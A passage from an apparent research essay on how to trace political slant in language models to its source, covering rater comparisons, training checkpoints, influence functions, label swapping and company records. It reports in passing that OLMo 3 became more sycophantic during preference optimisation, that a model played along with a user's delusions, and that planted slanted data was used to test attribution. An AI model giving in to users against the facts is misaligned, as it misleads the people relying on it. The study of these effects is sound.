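To find out how much of the remaining 7.5 points comes from political position and how much from writing quality, researchers need pairs of answers that differ only in position. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five non-political features, including length, jargon and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, so any other marks the rewriting might leave would not be confined to one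 of them.

One study compared the preferences of four reward models and three AI judges with the majority view of three people per pair of responses. The models disagreed with the people in 39.4% of cases. On average, people slightly tended to reject responses with the features studied (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model tended to prefer them (+0.36).

A political test would use two versions of the same answer, one supporting a policy and one opposing it, with length, tone and quality of evidence as similar as possible. If politically balanced panels of raters had no preference between the versions, but a reward model trained on their choices favoured the left-leaning one, the raters' opinions would be an unlikely cause. Keeping everything else equal would be harder than with jargon, because the evidence for one side of a policy may be better.

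### Measuring every stage

If a developer saves copies of a model during training, researchers can put the same questions to each copy and see when the slant appears. A slant that is fully present before preference optimisation is less likely to come from the raters. If it appears only during preference optimisation, pretraining and example answers are less likely causes, although preference optimisation may have brought out an existing lean. The timing can't rule out that the company intended the slant, because a company can choose pretraining text for political reasons too.

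Bhatia and colleagues measured positions every 100 or 500 steps during fine-tuning, but their study began after pretraining. *It's the humans, not the data* compared base models only with finished chatbots. It couldn't separate the effects of example answers from those of ratings, or tell a deliberate aim from a side effect, so it recommends testing intermediate copies of the models next.

*Where do LLM values come from* followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through five stages of training. It used 43,960 queries, each forcing the model to choose between two of 265 values, to rank the values at every stage. The ranking changed most during the main round of supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and least during the final reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Fine-tuning moved the model towards values associated with safety, and preference optimisation moved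 it part of the way back.

Preference optimisation can evidently change a model's values, but human raters can't have been directly responsible for the change in OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that, apart from the pairs that match a large model's answer with a small one's, most of OLMo 3's preference data come from GPT-4.1, which chose the winner and loser of 125,000 pairs from the answers of 23 open models. Researchers who find the training stage at which a model's values changed therefore still have to check who or what supplied the preferences.

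A change in how often a model refuses requests can also look like a change in its values. *Where do LLM values come from* found that in many of the leading models it examined, a value's rank was strongly correlated with the share of answers expressing it that were refusals. A model that starts refusing more often might seem to have moved left only because it declines more requests for offensive jokes.

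The early stages of training are the hardest to measure. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, compared OLMo 3 before and after a short round of fine-tuning on several behaviours, including a "liberal lean". Only 14.5% of the model's replies were usable as an assistant's answers before fine-tuning, against 49% afterwards. Starting the earlier model's replies with "Okay," or counting only usable replies narrowed the gap between the two models on every behaviour. A sizeable gap remained on three behaviours, but not on the liberal lean. Much of the apparent new slant was probably the model learning to answer questions at all.

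Companies can run this test on their own models, but outsiders can do so only if the developer publishes both the training data and intermediate copies of the model. Of the three models that *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* examined, only OLMo 3 had both available for its later training stages.

### Tracing a slant to individual records

Training data attribution is a set of methods for estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. One standard approach, the influence function, estimates what would happen if a record $d$ counted slightly more in training:

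$$\text{influence}(d) = -\,\nabla L(\text{test})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

The loss $L$ is low when the model assigns an answer a high probability. The gradient $\nabla L$ describes how the loss changes when the model's internal numbers change slightly, and the matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes in turn. A negative result means giving the record more weight would make the tested answer more likely.

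*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) adapts this formula to reward models. It scores every human choice by its effect on a set of test comparisons that the researcher supplies. To look for slant, the researcher could use pairs in which the left-leaning answer wins. The raters whose choices scored most negative would be pushing the reward model to the left. *Concept Influence* (2026) develops attribution for a whole concept instead of a single answer, which is better suited to studying slant because a single answer doesn't amount to one.

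An influence score only estimates a record's effect on the model. To test that estimate, researchers can remove the high-scoring records, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* did this with OLMo 2, which had learned during preference optimisation to comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse. Retraining without the flagged pairs significantly reduced this compliance.

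Rosser and Lee tested whether removing selected training examples would reduce the liberal lean. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and scored each example's contribution to the lean using several methods, including influence functions and an AI judge that read every example. Then they removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and trained again. The lean hardly changed, and targeted removal worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

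The AI judge could find a concentrated cause when there was one. When the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, the resulting model gave badly misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random reduced this to 13.9%, and removing the 6,000 that the judge picked out reduced it to zero.

Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned a model only on programming problems, and it still showed the liberal lean. This counts against the idea that a few thousand political examples taught it. They suspect that the lean was already part of an assistant-like character the model had picked up earlier, and that almost any chat training brings it out. The experiment was small, with 100 test questions per behaviour and about 1% of the usual fine-tuning data. It also tested training on example answers, so it doesn't directly rule out preference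 data as a cause.

Preference data can carry a trait just as diffusely. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* measured how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference optimisation, although the data contained no clear example of this behaviour and removing up to 60,000 records had little effect. However, the model that wrote many of the chosen answers gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the one that wrote the rejected answers. Training on those pairs produced a rate of 35% with the original labels and 0.6% when the chosen and rejected labels were swapped.

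Researchers could test where a model's political slant comes from by swapping the chosen and rejected labels in its preference data. If the difference between chosen and rejected answers produces the slant, training on the swapped labels should push the model the other way, but if the slant comes from earlier training, it should largely survive. The swap would also reward worse writing, so the test works best with pairs of answers of similar quality.

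A list of "most influential" records also calls for caution because, as *Where do LLM values come from* points out, every behaviour has a most influential record, whatever its real cause. In one example, a model had learned to go along with a user's delusions. The top-scoring record rewarded compliance and the bottom-scoring one rewarded refusal, but the scores did not explain why the model learned to comply rather than refuse.

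Whether training data attribution traces a bias to a particular group of raters may also depend on the kind of method used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or overlapping words, agreed moderately well about which training records mattered, but methods of different kinds agreed little.

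Training also involves chance, so a record that seems influential in one run may not be in the next. *f-INE* (2025) uses a statistical test to establish influence across this randomness. The paper tested its method by adding 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to a clean dataset. One answer listed two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives and then remarked that critics saw them as "more about optics than effective change". Planting a known slant is a sensible way to check any attribution method before using it on data where nobody knows the answer.

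Simple correlations between data and behaviour are limited by how few relevant documents the data contains. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared OLMo's leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases with the positions in its later training data and found no significant link. But the example answers had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases, and the preference data for only ten, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

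Researchers can also predict how a model will change before training it. *Where do LLM values come from* compared a dataset's average direction with the direction of each value inside the model, then checked which values rose after training. The predictions were usually better than chance, even from 1% of the data, which again suggests that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset. The paper describes its overall results as somewhat inconclusive, partly because the method may mostly be predicting whether a model will refuse more or less. Still, a correct forecast of a political shift, published before training, would be better evidence than a cause identified afterwards.

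### Before and after a change of policy

When a company announces a new political rule on a known date, researchers can compare its models from before and after, but they also need to know how other companies' models changed over the same period. Suppose the company's share of left-leaning answers falls from 60% to 48%, while its rivals' average falls from 58% to 53%. If the company's share would otherwise have fallen by as much as its rivals' average, the rule accounts for seven of the 12 points. Several measurements from before the rule would help show whether that assumption is reasonable.

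If the chatbot's answers shifted on the subjects the rule covers, with no similar shift on other subjects, that would count against pretraining as the whole explanation. It would also show that the company could have reduced the slant earlier. If the answers didn't change after the rule took effect, that would count against the idea that such rules produce the slant. Researchers could learn little about the raters' influence from either result unless they knew whether the company had also changed its raters, because new guidelines may affect the model through the raters' choices.

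A new model usually comes with both new data and new standing instructions. Someone with access to the old and new versions can partly separate the effects of these changes by testing each model with each set of instructions. The New York Times's test of Grok under instructions from different dates covers part of this design. It was informative because instructions are easy to swap, but training can't be undone in the same way.

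Old versions also disappear, as Grok 3 did. Llama is a better subject because anyone who has downloaded Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 can keep testing them, and Meta announced its correction when it released Llama 4. But Llama 4 also has a different base model, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the correction. Meta could isolate it by training the new base model under its old political rules and comparing the result with Llama 4.

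### Whether a company corrects both sides' errors

A company that wants neutral answers should be about as willing to fix a right-wing slant as a left-wing one of the same size. To test this, researchers would collect examples of both slants, have people from both parties rate how serious each one is, and record which ones the company fixes and how quickly.

The number of corrections in each direction is misleading without the number of faults in each direction. Suppose a model has 80 left-leaning faults and 20 right-leaning ones, and the company fixes half of each. It will have made 40 corrections toward the right and 10 toward the left, which looks partisan even though the rates are equal. If it instead fixed 60 of the 80 and 5 of the 20, the rates would be 75% and 25%, and the difference would need explaining.

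Unequal correction rates would count against the view that the slant is purely an accident of the data, but they wouldn't prove a partisan aim. Staff may overlook a slant they agree with, some faults are harder to fix, and a complaint from a newspaper or the company's owner gets attention that an ordinary user's doesn't. Researchers could reduce the last problem by submitting matched reports themselves, randomizing which side's fault they report first and which account they use. Equal rates would be good evidence against a partisan aim, at least in the handling of complaints, but wouldn't show how the slant got in.

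Outsiders can get some of this information from public complaints and repeated tests, but the company has the full list of reported faults, including those it decided not to fix. xAI's leaked training document, with its one-sided examples of errors, is only partial evidence because it doesn't show what xAI did when someone reported a right-wing error.

### Internal records

The most direct evidence about motive is a record of the company choosing between options whose political effects it knew. For example, an internal test might show that one of two equally helpful and accurate training runs leans further left. A memo recording that a manager picked it for that reason would be strong evidence of a partisan aim. If the manager picked it because users preferred its style, the slant would be a by-product. If the company knew about the slant and didn't use a remedy that had no drawbacks, it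 tolerated the slant.

Records could also count against each explanation. If a company had tried a politically balanced panel and got the same slant, its original raters would be an unlikely cause. If tests showed that the model was neutral before preference optimisation, pretraining and example answers would be less likely causes. Evidence that staff had repeatedly tried and failed to remove the slant would count against the explanation that the company intended it.

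The documents that would help separate the explanations include every dated version of the rater guidelines, the criteria for hiring raters, the political test results for each candidate model, and the reasons for choosing one candidate over another. AI companies hold most of these, and the firms that supply raters hold some. Courts, regulators and legislators can demand them, but which documents they get depends on what they request.

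Documents can mislead too. Leaks are selective, and a message in a chat channel may be a joke rather than a policy. People also give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, or avoid writing down the real ones. A statement of intent doesn't show that the plan worked, as xAI found with Grok, so records are most useful alongside tests of the models from the same dates.

### What openly built models can show

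Researchers can use models with public training data to test whether a slant requires corporate intent. If researchers publish every step of a model's training, no step has a political purpose, and the model still leans left, then a slant can arise without anyone wanting it. Rosser and Lee found evidence of this kind, a liberal lean after training on programming problems.

OLMo 3 isn't fully independent of the companies, however. GPT-4.1 judged many of its preference pairs, and the later part of its pretraining included the Tülu 3 examples, some of which GPT-4o wrote. If OpenAI had deliberately given its models a slant, OLMo 3 could have picked it up without its developers intending it.

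Pythia avoids most of this problem because its pretraining text dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and so can't include ChatGPT's answers. Most of the reward models that Fulay and colleagues built on Pythia still leaned left after training on facts alone, including some whose facts didn't come from AI models. This is better evidence that a lean can arise without corporate intent. However, it concerns reward models rather than finished chatbots, and the style of the test statements may explain part of the lean.

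Such results show that a slant can arise without intent, but they can't show that intent was absent at OpenAI, Google or any other company. Finding a slant of the same size in an open model and a commercial one wouldn't settle the question either. If both leaned left by ten points, the company might have left its model alone, or it might have removed a larger slant that came from the text and added some of its own. An open model does provide a baseline. If a commercial model leans much further than an open one trained on similar text, the difference needs another explanation, and the places to look for it are the company's raters, example answers and rules.
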